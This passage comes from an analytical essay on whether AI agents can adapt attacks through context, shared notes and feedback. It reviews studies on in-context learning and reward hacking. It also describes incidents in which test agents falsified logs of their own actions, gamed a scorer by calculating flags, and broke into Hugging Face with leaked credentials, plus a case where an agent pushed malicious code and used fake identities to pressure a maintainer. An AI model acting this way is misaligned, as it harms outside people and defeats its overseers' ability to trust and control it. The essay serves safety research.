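Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report the closest thing to Byrnes's experiment in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They then tested this model and others like it on Python programming, with a few example programs in the context. Each model had 100 tries at each problem and passed if any of them worked.

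The models solved some of the problems, but every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting success, the context included a simple cipher function that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that reverses it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Even so, it fits Byrnes's view quite well, because mathematicians were writing about inverse functions long before 1931, so the model was applying an old idea in a new notation.

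Models trained on modern web text, which includes code, did far better. The older-text models improved with size, but slowly.

This is only suggestive evidence for Byrnes. The model has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and much of its training text came from error-filled scans of old books. In controlled tests, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The model also received example programs instead of a textbook, and its developers had trained it for conversation, not for the long written reasoning that Mallen's reply depends on.

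### Beyond the tasks seen in training

Researchers can properly test the simpler question of whether a model can learn a task in context when that task lies outside its training range. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this with small transformers and linear functions. Each function had ten weights, which together define a direction in ten-dimensional space. The context contained example inputs with their answers, and the transformer had to predict the answer for a new input.

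The researchers trained the transformers only on directions within a certain angle of one fixed direction, then tested them on directions all around the sphere, including some nearly opposite the fixed one.

If the cap extended less than about 120° from its centre, the transformer did well inside the cap and badly outside it. With wider caps, it did about equally well everywhere. Adding noise to the answers moved the threshold to about 135°, and small nonlinear functions showed a similar switch. Transformers with two, three and ten layers all switched at about 120°, so more layers didn't help with this kind of generalisation.

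The threshold was around 120° in both ten and three dimensions, although a 120° cap covers about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions and only 75% in three. This suggests that the transformers did not need training on nearly every direction to succeed outside the cap. A 45° cap, which covers less than 1% of directions in ten dimensions, was already enough for some success outside it. With too few different training functions, the transformers memorised them and failed on new ones even inside the cap.

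The Bayesian account, in which context shifts belief between hypotheses, implies a hard limit in this experiment. For any candidate function w,

p(w | examples) ∝ p(w) · p(examples | w)

Here p(w) is the probability of w before seeing the examples. If it is zero, the product is zero however well w fits them, so evidence can't favour a hypothesis the model can't represent. A perfect Bayesian reasoner that gave zero probability to every direction outside the training cap could never settle on one, even if all 50 examples in its context supported it.

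The transformers beat this ideal reasoner outside the cap because they hadn't learned the boundaries of their training data exactly. Those trained on wide caps had learned something close to ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, which works in any direction. Those trained on narrow caps stayed specialised, which let them do well on familiar functions with fewer examples than least squares needs.

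In-context learning is limited by the range of hypotheses the trained network can represent, rather than by the list of training tasks, and that range can be much wider than the training data. Byrnes agrees that Bayesian inference is only as good as its hypotheses, but he thinks a truly new field lies far outside the ones a language model has, however long the context.

Goddard and colleagues don't refute that, because a new linear function isn't a new concept. Their main experiment kept the same kind of rule throughout and changed only the numbers in it. They also cite one study in which transformers largely failed when the relationship between inputs and answers changed after training, and another in which the models failed on linear functions whose directions were at right angles to those in training.

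### Patterns that models encode but don't use

Models sometimes pick up a pattern from their context but can't do much with it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned 16 or 25 unrelated words to positions on a hidden map, either a line or a square grid, so the words' ordinary meanings gave no clue to the layout. They then showed models a long list of these words that revealed which ones were neighbours. On a grid, for example, each word in the list was followed by a randomly chosen neighbour.

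Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters inferred the map, at least internally. As the list got longer, their representations of the words shifted until words that were close on the map had similar representations.

The models could use this map if they only had to continue the list. They reliably produced a word that could come next, much as the models Balcells and colleagues studied used their belief states to predict the next letter. But when the list was in the user's message and the answer started a few tokens later, the models struggled to use the map, even though it was just as accurate.

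A harder test added examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The open models mostly did badly, and their better scores were around 40%, on the 16-word grid. Guessing any neighbouring word would score 33% on the version with a one-step rule.

Lepori and colleagues then told the models the coordinates of every word. Some models now scored over 75% on the 16-word grid, so they could learn the rule from examples. They mainly struggled to apply it to a map they had worked out themselves.

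The same test was hard for leading reasoning models of 2025. The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash longer lists and let them reason in writing before answering. Some did fairly well when the map was a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Hints about the grid's size and the type of rule raised accuracy, but not to perfect scores. When the prompt gave the coordinates, both Gemini models got nearly everything right.

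Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning usually made its results worse, as Mallen's view would predict. Turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash often improved its results, sometimes by a lot. The researchers speculate that Flash then had to rely on its internal map instead of a faulty written version of it.

These results seem to count against the idea that models learn freely from context, but they only weakly support Byrnes's explanation. A square grid is a familiar concept, and only the placement of the words was new, so the idea can't have been too deep for the models' layers. The models seem to have had trouble moving information from one part of a computation to another, which better training might fix.

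The result with coordinates supports Mallen's argument. The same information became usable once it was in plain text, so a model that wrote down the correct map could probably have applied the rule. GPT-5 and the Gemini models couldn't reliably write down the map. An agent with tools might find this easier, since it could run a short program to count which words appear next to each other.

### Knowledge found only in the context

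Other tests look more like ordinary work. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 500 contexts full of information that models could hardly have learned in training, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented programming language. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the 1,899 tasks. The ten models averaged 17.2% overall and 11.8% on tasks that involved finding laws in experimental data or working within a simulated environment.

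Dou and colleagues conclude that models are remarkably poor at learning from context. But without the context, the models solved less than 1% of the tasks, so nearly all their successes depended on information that training hadn't supplied.

The failures were also less complete than the headline score suggests. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on a checklist that averages about 17 items. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved under 23% of the tasks. In 281 tasks it missed only one requirement, and about three quarters of those misses concerned a local rule or format rather than a fact. A model might, for example, notice a missing entry in an event log but leave out the exact warning label that the manual requires.

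When asked to list what the context required, GPT-5.1 recovered 94% of the rules on the checklists. Zhong and colleagues then had it write such a list before each task, check its answer against the list and fix any mistakes, which raised its score from 22.6% to 28.1%. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that models overlook instructions they can understand.

An attack may depend on getting every detail right, so a near miss can be as useless as a complete failure. But the target often responds with an error message, and the agent can then correct the detail and try again, which CL-bench doesn't let models do.

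None of this tests Byrnes's claim directly. A model given the laws of an invented country hasn't seen those laws before, but it already knows what a law is. It can understand the contexts in CL-bench largely by combining concepts it already has, and Byrnes never disputed that models can do this.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares storing lessons in text with storing them in weights. It took one small model, Qwen3-8B, through three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. A method that rewrote the model's prompt quickly raised its financial score, but almost all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. Only one method, which changed the weights, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

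According to the paper, prompts alone weren't enough in most of the settings tested. One exception relevant to attacks was an agent working through a chain of related tasks in a changing environment. A written playbook improved its results at every chain length, as retraining did, although success still fell as the chains got longer. An agent that keeps attacking one system is closer to this case than to a student who switches from finance to biology.

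### What the limit leaves open

One recent result might seem to refute Byrnes. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, so it is hard to argue that language models can't contribute to deep and original work.

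But the proof doesn't show how much Claude learned from context. It builds on many published theorems, and nobody has separated what Claude worked out along the way from what it had already learned in training. Alpöge also guided the work to the right starting point before Claude outpaced him.

Even if Byrnes is right, most attacks don't require anything like a new branch of mathematics. An intruder usually combines known techniques against a new target. An agent can take notes on the target's software, how its parts connect and the mistakes its administrators made, and it can understand these facts with concepts already in its weights. Similarly, a coding agent that finds a flaw in its grader has probably found a variation on one that programmers have written about.

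Byrnes makes a similar allowance for programming. He thinks someone who had read two billion lines of code could complete programming tasks that take other people eight hours without learning anything new, because he doesn't count combining familiar things in new ways as learning. By that standard, an agent could break into a system nobody had broken into before without learning anything. But the distinction would matter little to the system's owner, and if the agent's notes made it more likely to get in, it still adapted adversarially.

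The limit would matter more for a defence that only a new theory could defeat, such as a cipher that resists all known mathematics. It might also give some protection to systems with many unusual, interlocking parts, because Byrnes thinks models are more likely to fail in strange private codebases. Relying on that protection would be risky, since good documentation could explain such a system in familiar terms, much as the coordinates explained the word map. The limit also applies only to a particular set of weights, and the next model may have trained on the ideas its predecessor lacked.

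## The case that agents sharing memory adapt as a group

The third position holds that fixed models and the text they can all read and edit form a system, which can get better at an attack because the text preserves what worked. For example, an agent that could never learn linear algebra from a textbook can still use a password that another agent has found. If this position is right, the dispute between Byrnes and Mallen matters less to a defender, because a group could improve a great deal even if each member learned very little.

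### How a group can improve when its members don't

An agent attempts something, records what happened and puts the record where other agents can find it. Some of them try the same thing, notice where it fails and post a better version. The next agent starts from that version, and the process repeats.

Suppose an attack has three steps, and an agent that reaches a step has a 1% chance of getting past it before its run ends. A lone agent completes the attack with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If 1,200 agents try separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.1%. Suppose instead that whenever an agent gets past a step, it posts instructions that let all later agents skip that step. Working one after another, the agents need about 100 runs per step, or 300 in total, so 1,200 runs will almost certainly be enough.

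In this example, the agents' chance of solving a new step stays at 1%. But an agent that arrives when only one step remains completes the attack 1% of the time, 10,000 times the rate of an agent with no notes. This meets the definition of adversarial adaptation and requires only the most modest grade, recalling a fact. The attack as a whole could still be new if no agent or training document had ever combined the three steps.

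Real groups will usually do worse than this. A wrong note wastes the time of every agent that relies on it. A trick that works for one agent may fail for another, and a defender may fix a flaw while agents are still sharing instructions for exploiting it. Agents that all follow the same note may also miss a better method that one of them would have found alone.

The notes also have to make sense to their readers, and Byrnes thinks a note is useless to a reader who lacks the ideas behind it. Copies of one model can usually understand each other's notes because they have the same ideas in their weights. The exception would be a note that relies on an idea the writer developed during its own run, but Byrnes doubts that models can do much of that.

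### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 trajectories and a copy of the agents' messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI also published its own technical report.

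The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each received a program with a known vulnerability and had to use the vulnerability to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents. It meant to isolate them from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

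The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had judged its task impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the messages were so terse that an outsider could hardly follow them, yet other agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

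Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. Another agent later obtained the real flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the calculated one. After that, an agent that read the board could get its flag without solving the task.

The agents' findings also outlasted their own runs. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent decided to skip one piece of analysis because the founder had already done it. The new agent later coordinated much of the group's work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments from it, directly or through other agents.

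The agents also refined one another's methods, most clearly a technique for falsifying the record of their own actions. On 9 July, one agent posted a limited version with code that others could run, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had falsified their records to some extent. On 11 July, a different agent removed the main limitation, and a few hours later another published a more powerful version.

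At least three agents seem to have found such a technique before the 9 July post, but their versions didn't spread. One stopped running about 22 seconds after succeeding, probably because the experiment had crashed it. The other two don't seem to have posted easy-to-use code. If the investigators' reconstructed times are right, the discovery made little difference to the group until an agent shared it in a usable form.

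Agents also copied ways of organising themselves. One set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. Another independently set one up the next day, and other agents copied it. By the end of 13 July, over 19,000 messages had gone through mailboxes. On the last day, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents started signing their messages cryptographically. A later wave of agents found the board and copied the practice from the posts they read there.

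The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted its version, and hundreds more abandoned other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of the company's servers. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several computing clusters in under 13 hours.

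Of 533 agents that were active on the board during this period and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Some may have done so only briefly. This shows how quickly shared text could redirect the agents' effort, which might also matter for the spread of misaligned aims, but it doesn't show that the agents had become more capable.

Agents could also use shared text to restrain each other. One agent thought of emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering, and the first one obeyed. Other attempts at coordination were less effective. For example, one agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

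### What a lone agent couldn't have done

Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached, even over a very long run. These included building solvable versions of many impossible tasks and getting information about the program that would score them.

The best support for this judgement is that a lone agent couldn't have run some of the experiments. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see what the scorer did next. With the board, agents could arrange for information about the scorer to reach others after their own runs ended. Most attempts failed, but on 11 July one revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. It seems that a dozen or more agents had offered help with that attempt, and later agents used the result to plan more precise experiments.

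The board also let agents learn from mistakes that ended another agent's run. An agent that crashes its own environment can't use the lesson itself. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash its environment, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the damage was permanent and posted warnings against repeating the test. Progress often depended on volunteers like this one, which accepted a high risk of failing their own task so that others could use the result.

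The case is weaker for milestones that a single agent could at least have attempted. Wijk and colleagues say they can't tell how hard some of these were without further experiments. In the period they studied, the group never reached its real goal of finding a general way to fool the scorer, and some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a model would read their trajectories to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag they had learned to calculate on the first night. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to fool the check they expected, and broke into another company in the process.

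The agents did correct some of their other mistakes. When their environments kept resetting, they first blamed memory errors, but dropped this theory after several agents reported resets without signs of memory trouble. They could probably correct this mistake because agents were still around to describe a reset after it happened, but not to report what happened after they submitted an answer. A group that shares notes can therefore keep building on a false belief as long as none of its members can report a result that contradicts it.

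Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, analyse most of it. They warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the group was.

### The conditions behind it

The agents on the board mostly had tasks that no model could do. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This helps explain why sharing was worthwhile, because agents with impossible tasks all needed a way to pass without solving them, whereas solvable tasks required many different solutions.

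Many agents also ran for days, which gave them time to exhaust the ordinary approaches, find one another and read what the others had posted. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to join the board.

To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that its products use to block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the products' system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a user's request. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that restoring the system prompt and software from its products could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The same kind of model might therefore behave very differently in a product. But a company that runs many agents for days on a hard problem, with one shared repository, would recreate some of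 the same conditions.

In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compared this incident with others at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They found that in each case an agent had a goal, couldn't reach it by the permitted route and improvised another. An agent can do this alone, and the founder of the main board was already probing the repository before it posted its first message. When agents share memory, one agent's way round an obstacle can become available to all of them. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that they studied only cases that organisations noticed and disclosed, so they can't show how common such behaviour is or test what causes it.

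### Habits from training, findings from text

Some of the improvement in this incident may have come from training rather than the shared text. OpenAI reports that agents started using the repository as a message board in May, during training runs, and that the internal model behind most of the attack was being trained while this unintended message board existed. OpenAI had also trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

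OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels to collaborate and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

Before July, agents left notes, other agents used them, and training made this behaviour more likely. At least part of the adaptation therefore came from training, even though nobody intended it. The case for adaptation without training has to rest on the July tests, when the text changed without any change to the weights.

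OpenAI accidentally came close to testing whether agents needed the old messages to set up shared boards. On 6 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, it switched to a new copy of the repository, which wiped those messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had set up new boards. They can't have got the idea from the deleted messages, so the weights probably already contained either the habit of looking for a shared channel or the ability to reinvent one.

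The wipe is much weaker evidence of whether the agents needed the old findings, because OpenAI had also blocked the flaw that gave earlier agents administrator access to the repository. The new agents took until 13 July to get that access by a different route, and the missing notes, the repair or both could have caused the delay.

Some findings can only have spread between agents as text. On 11 July, agents extracted secret credentials from Hugging Face's own servers and posted them on the board. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol took one from the board and used it to read ten rows of a protected dataset. Such a secret would almost certainly not have been in any model's training data, and the agent could use it because it had read the board.

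The two models can also be roughly compared. Sol accounted for about 10% of the trajectories that OpenAI matched to the main board (122 of 1,196), but only about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI says that the internal model developed most of the methods and that Sol played a much smaller part, which included repeating an exploit that had already worked for another agent. This would make sense if training determined how readily a model joined the attack and the board supplied many of the methods it used.

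But we can't conclude much from the comparison. OpenAI says that some of its other models also learned in training to use improvised channels, so Sol may have had a weaker version of the same habit. The two models are similar in scale but differ in other aspects of their training. Wijk and colleagues also don't say how many agents of each model OpenAI launched, so readers can't work out how often each model's agents found the board.

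A later episode is better evidence that findings could pass between models. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI had given this model different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The new agents might eventually have found their own way in, but the keys and code made that unnecessary.

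### The missing control

Measuring how much the board helped would require running the same agents on the same tasks without it. The many thousands of agents that never found the board are not a fair comparison, because those that did tended to have impossible tasks and longer runs, and might have gone further even if they had worked alone.

A proper experiment would give some agents a shared board and others only private notes, with the same total computation for each group, since extra computation can improve results on its own. A useful third group would get a board full of messages about unrelated tasks. If that group did as well as the agents with the ordinary shared board, the benefit would have to come from something like greater persistence, and little of it from the findings the agents shared.

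The researchers could then record when each agent started and how often it reached a fixed milestone. If the third position is right, agents that start later should do better than earlier ones when they share a board, but no better when they don't. Repeating the experiment with a model that had never trained with a board would separate the habit of sharing from the value of what agents share.

Nobody is likely to do this with the original model, because OpenAI shut it down after the incident and Wijk and colleagues never had access to it. Researchers could use other models instead, as long as they used simulated targets and kept the agents off the real internet.

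### The AISI incident

Agents can also pass on information without a common repository. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran seven models on two simulated hacking challenges, 122 runs in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

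The agents had no message board, but AISI had given them open access to the internet. One of them left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and files it had created. Later agents found these and used them. An agent can also use shared text to mislead others. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised AISI's technical report, mentions a message falsely telling the next AI agent that the malicious code had already been approved.

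The runs weren't independent, because later agents used what an earlier one had left behind. AISI adds that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The 8% rate (10 of 122) is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a fresh agent would do something like this.

Some of the conditions resembled OpenAI's. AISI had switched off the developers' hacking classifiers, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so impossible tasks can't fully explain this behavior.

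In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also used compaction, to test how far a summary determined what the agent did next. They compacted the trajectory of the attack on the open-source project at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then let the model continue from the summary in a simulation.

The researchers then edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though after about four edits it would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. Adding a section that instructed it not to attack worked much better, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

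Järviniemi and colleagues also gave the edited summaries to other models that had not helped plan the attack. Five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently continued it. Another, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, produced no attacks, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

This experiment varied the text while keeping the model fixed, then varied the model, which the Hugging Face investigation couldn't do. Both changes made a difference. The experiment supports one part of the third position, that an agent will often continue an attack another model began, working from only a written summary. It doesn't show whether the summary made any agent better at attacking, because the simulation tested only whether agents would continue.

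## Whether feedback in the context steers improvement

To adapt an attack to a particular defence, an agent has to do more of what worked and less of what failed. Better results after ten attempts don't prove that the agent is doing this, because rereading its attempts might just prompt it to use what it learned in training.

Whether feedback steers an agent's improvement matters to defenders because they control much of what an attacker sees, such as whether a failed login comes with a reason. Hiding or faking feedback should slow the attack if the agent relies on it to improve, but hiding it is wasted effort if the agent improves just as much without it.

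### Models that improve with scores

Song and colleagues tested whether scores alone could make a model better, using a deliberately simple loop. The software gives the model a task and scores its answer with a number. The next prompt includes every answer and score so far, plus an instruction. In one version, the instruction alternates between asking for a completely different answer and asking for one that beats the previous answers. In another, the model chooses between the two on each attempt.

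One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and, with a different prompt, scored each step by how likely it was to lead to 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the model began with 10 − 4 = 6. This step correctly earned the top score of 3, because (13 − 9) × 6 = 24. Its next step, 13 − 6 = 7, earned 0 because the remaining numbers, 7 and 9, can't make 24. The scores therefore showed the model fairly precisely where it had gone wrong.

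Within 50 attempts, the alternating version solved 90% of the 100 problems, and the version that let the model choose solved 84%. Repeated sampling solved only 49%, even though it had a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model criticises its own work in words, solved 47% and 44%.

At most part of this gap seems to come from the model seeing its earlier answers and avoiding repeating them. The model did significantly worse when the researchers removed the scores and only asked for something different each time, and it also did worse when they set every score to zero.

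The method also worked on ScienceWorld, a text-based game of school science experiments. GPT-4.1 mini's best scores averaged 88 out of 100, compared with 75 for repeated sampling and 83 for Self-Refine. But on a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode got 80% with the method and 83% with Self-Refine.

In the test most relevant to security, GPT-4.1 mini had to write abstracts for 30 papers, given their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended. Each attempt was scored on how much of the real abstract's wording it contained. The scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while those from repeated sampling and Reflexion soon levelled off. Because the model couldn't have memorised the abstracts, it seems to have extracted information about hidden text from the scores alone, much as an agent might recover a secret from a grader's scores. However, a longer abstract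 can score higher just by including more words, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model was getting closer to the original.

### What happens when the scores are false

Kwon and colleagues tested flipped and random scores, which Song and colleagues had not, using a similar loop with the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen-3.5-9B. In one condition, the context contained the model's past attempts with their true scores. The other conditions used the same kind of record but replaced the scores with random ones, left them out, or flipped them so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst. If scores steer improvement, flipping them should make the model perform worse than repeated sampling.

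Feedback in the context didn't steer improvement. On two sets of programming problems and on ScienceWorld, the model did clearly better with its past attempts than without them, whatever scores were attached to those attempts. It did slightly worse with flipped scores on the programming problems, and about as well with random or missing scores as with true ones. But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. On ScienceWorld, the model did about 2 points better with true scores than with none, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 11.

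Each condition in this experiment produced its own attempts, so the records could come to differ in more than their scores. Kwon and colleagues therefore also gave six models the same five past attempts at each problem and changed only the scores. In 213 of the 360 problem-model pairs, the model did not improve over repeated sampling. In another 133, it improved but did at least as well with flipped or random scores as with true ones. The model improved and did best with the true scores in only 14 pairs.

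The figure of 14 is weaker evidence that scores don't matter than it appears. If scores made no difference and ties never happened, true scores would still beat both kinds of false score by chance in about a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or roughly 49. Getting only 14 suggests that ties were common, probably because a model that solves a problem perfectly in every condition can't do better with true scores. Kwon and colleagues counted ties as evidence that scores didn't matter. When they let the record build up over many attempts, true scores did best in half of the improved problems on one programming benchmark.

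More capable models improved more often but didn't depend more on scores. GPT-5-mini improved on 39 of its 60 problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 10. For each model, true scores gave the best results on only two problems.

### Copying past attempts

If the scores weren't responsible, the attempts themselves may have been, since Kwon and colleagues found that models tend to copy whatever attempts they see. Without any record, 16.3% of Qwen's programs happened to match one of ten stored attempts, compared with 34.3% when the researchers showed it those attempts without scores.

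Showing the record made the model more likely to copy even bad attempts. The rate at which it reproduced the worst attempt rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, and the rate for the best rose from 1.1% to 1.8%. Adding the true scores lowered the rate for the worst attempt to 2.5% and raised the rate for the best to 3.0%, so the model responded to scores in the right direction. But by the researchers' main measure, adding the true scores had at most 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised its rate from 3.0% to 13.2%. An instruction to stop imitating failures and try something different barely reduced copying.

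Qwen did about as well when the researchers shuffled the lines of the attempts in its context, or mixed them with lines from other programs until most no longer ran. It did worse with attempts at a different problem. The attempts probably help by showing roughly what a solution looks like, such as which functions it uses, and a broken program can show that too.

Copying earlier attempts is a handicap for an attacker, because a long log of failures may lead the agent back to approaches that failed. The software around the model can reduce this problem by keeping only the highest-scoring attempts, which worked better in Kwon and colleagues' tests than keeping the lowest-scoring ones. The scores then influence the agent even if the model makes no use of the numbers themselves, because they determine which attempts are in its context.

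The software can also replace the raw attempts with a written summary of what went wrong. This cut copying to about 12%, lower than with no record. On ScienceWorld, the summaries helped about as much as showing the raw attempts with their true scores. Deployed agents that use compaction or memory notes often work from summaries like these, so they may be less likely to repeat their failures.

### Why the two studies disagree

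Both studies used ScienceWorld but reached different conclusions about scores, which may be partly because they tested different models. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini for that game, while Kwon and colleagues used open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Kwon and colleagues note that models with more than 100 billion parameters remain untested.

The prompts may matter more. On ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues told Qwen to reply with one action "and no explanation", and on the programming problems they asked only for code, so it could not work out in writing which attempts to trust. When they let it write a short thought first in a side experiment, it reproduced the best attempt 5.7% of the time and the worst 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. This gap is much larger, but it comes from one small model. Frontier agents nearly always reason before they act, so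 the main results probably understate how much scores affect these agents.

The studies also removed scores in different ways. Giving every attempt a zero marks them all as failures, which might make the model less likely to build on its better answers, while leaving the scores out does not. Some of the harm Song and colleagues saw from zeros could therefore be due to misleading feedback, which would itself show that the scores influenced the models' answers.

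Like in-context learning, training that changes a model's weights can produce improvement under meaningless rewards, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes. In one experiment, two checkpoints of the OLMo-2 model trained on exactly the same outputs with the same random rewards, but the results differed. The rewards can't explain that difference, so it must come from what each checkpoint had already learned. So even in ordinary reinforcement learning, a rising score doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the rewards.

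Feedback that is only a number seems to help a model improve, but only weakly unless the model reasons about the number or software uses it to select what the model reads.

### Error messages carry more than scores

Real attackers seldom get only a numeric score as feedback. A server might report that a file doesn't exist or that a password is too short, and a failed test usually prints what it expected. Such messages can carry far more information than a pass-or-fail result, which gives at most one bit, or a score from 0 to 100, which gives fewer than seven.

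More detailed feedback can let a guesser succeed in far fewer tries without becoming more skilled. Someone guessing a random four-digit code needs about 5,000 tries on average if the lock shows only whether each guess succeeded. If it also shows which digits are right, ten tries are always enough. Guessing 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888 reveals every digit, and the tenth guess opens the lock.

Some evidence suggests that models also respond better to feedback in words than in numbers. Kwon and colleagues repeated the ScienceWorld experiment, replacing the numbers with four coarser labels, "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success". True labels helped about as much as true numbers, but flipping the labels did clear harm, while flipping the numbers had not.

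Models can also generate feedback themselves. In *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), software collected eight answers to a practice problem, treated the most common one as correct, told the model whether it had matched, and asked it to explain any mistake. After several similar problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 7.9% to 18.8%. The researchers didn't test false feedback. They also chose the final answer by majority vote, which can raise accuracy on its own, so it's unclear how much the explanations contributed. An attacker could use a similar method when the target doesn't reveal whether an attempt worked, but the feedback would mislead the model whenever the most common answer was wrong.

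### When following feedback means breaking the program

A model that follows feedback closely will also follow it when it's wrong. Chen and colleagues trace research on this to 2024, when Pan and colleagues and McKee-Reid and colleagues studied what they called in-context reward hacking. This happens when a model repeatedly revises its work in response to vague or faulty feedback and gradually drifts from what its developers wanted, with no change to its weights. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting posts to get more clicks might make them steadily more inflammatory, although nobody asked for that.

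The best measurements come from *COBALT* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), a paper mainly about training models to write code. In one experiment, a model wrote a program, saw the result of one test the program had failed, and revised it, up to eight times. Most problems had four of these visible tests, and the researchers made two of them wrong by swapping their expected outputs. They used a separate set of hidden tests, all correct, to check whether the program worked.

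This setup is harsh because a correct program fails only the two false tests. All the feedback it gets is therefore false, and satisfying it requires breaking the program.

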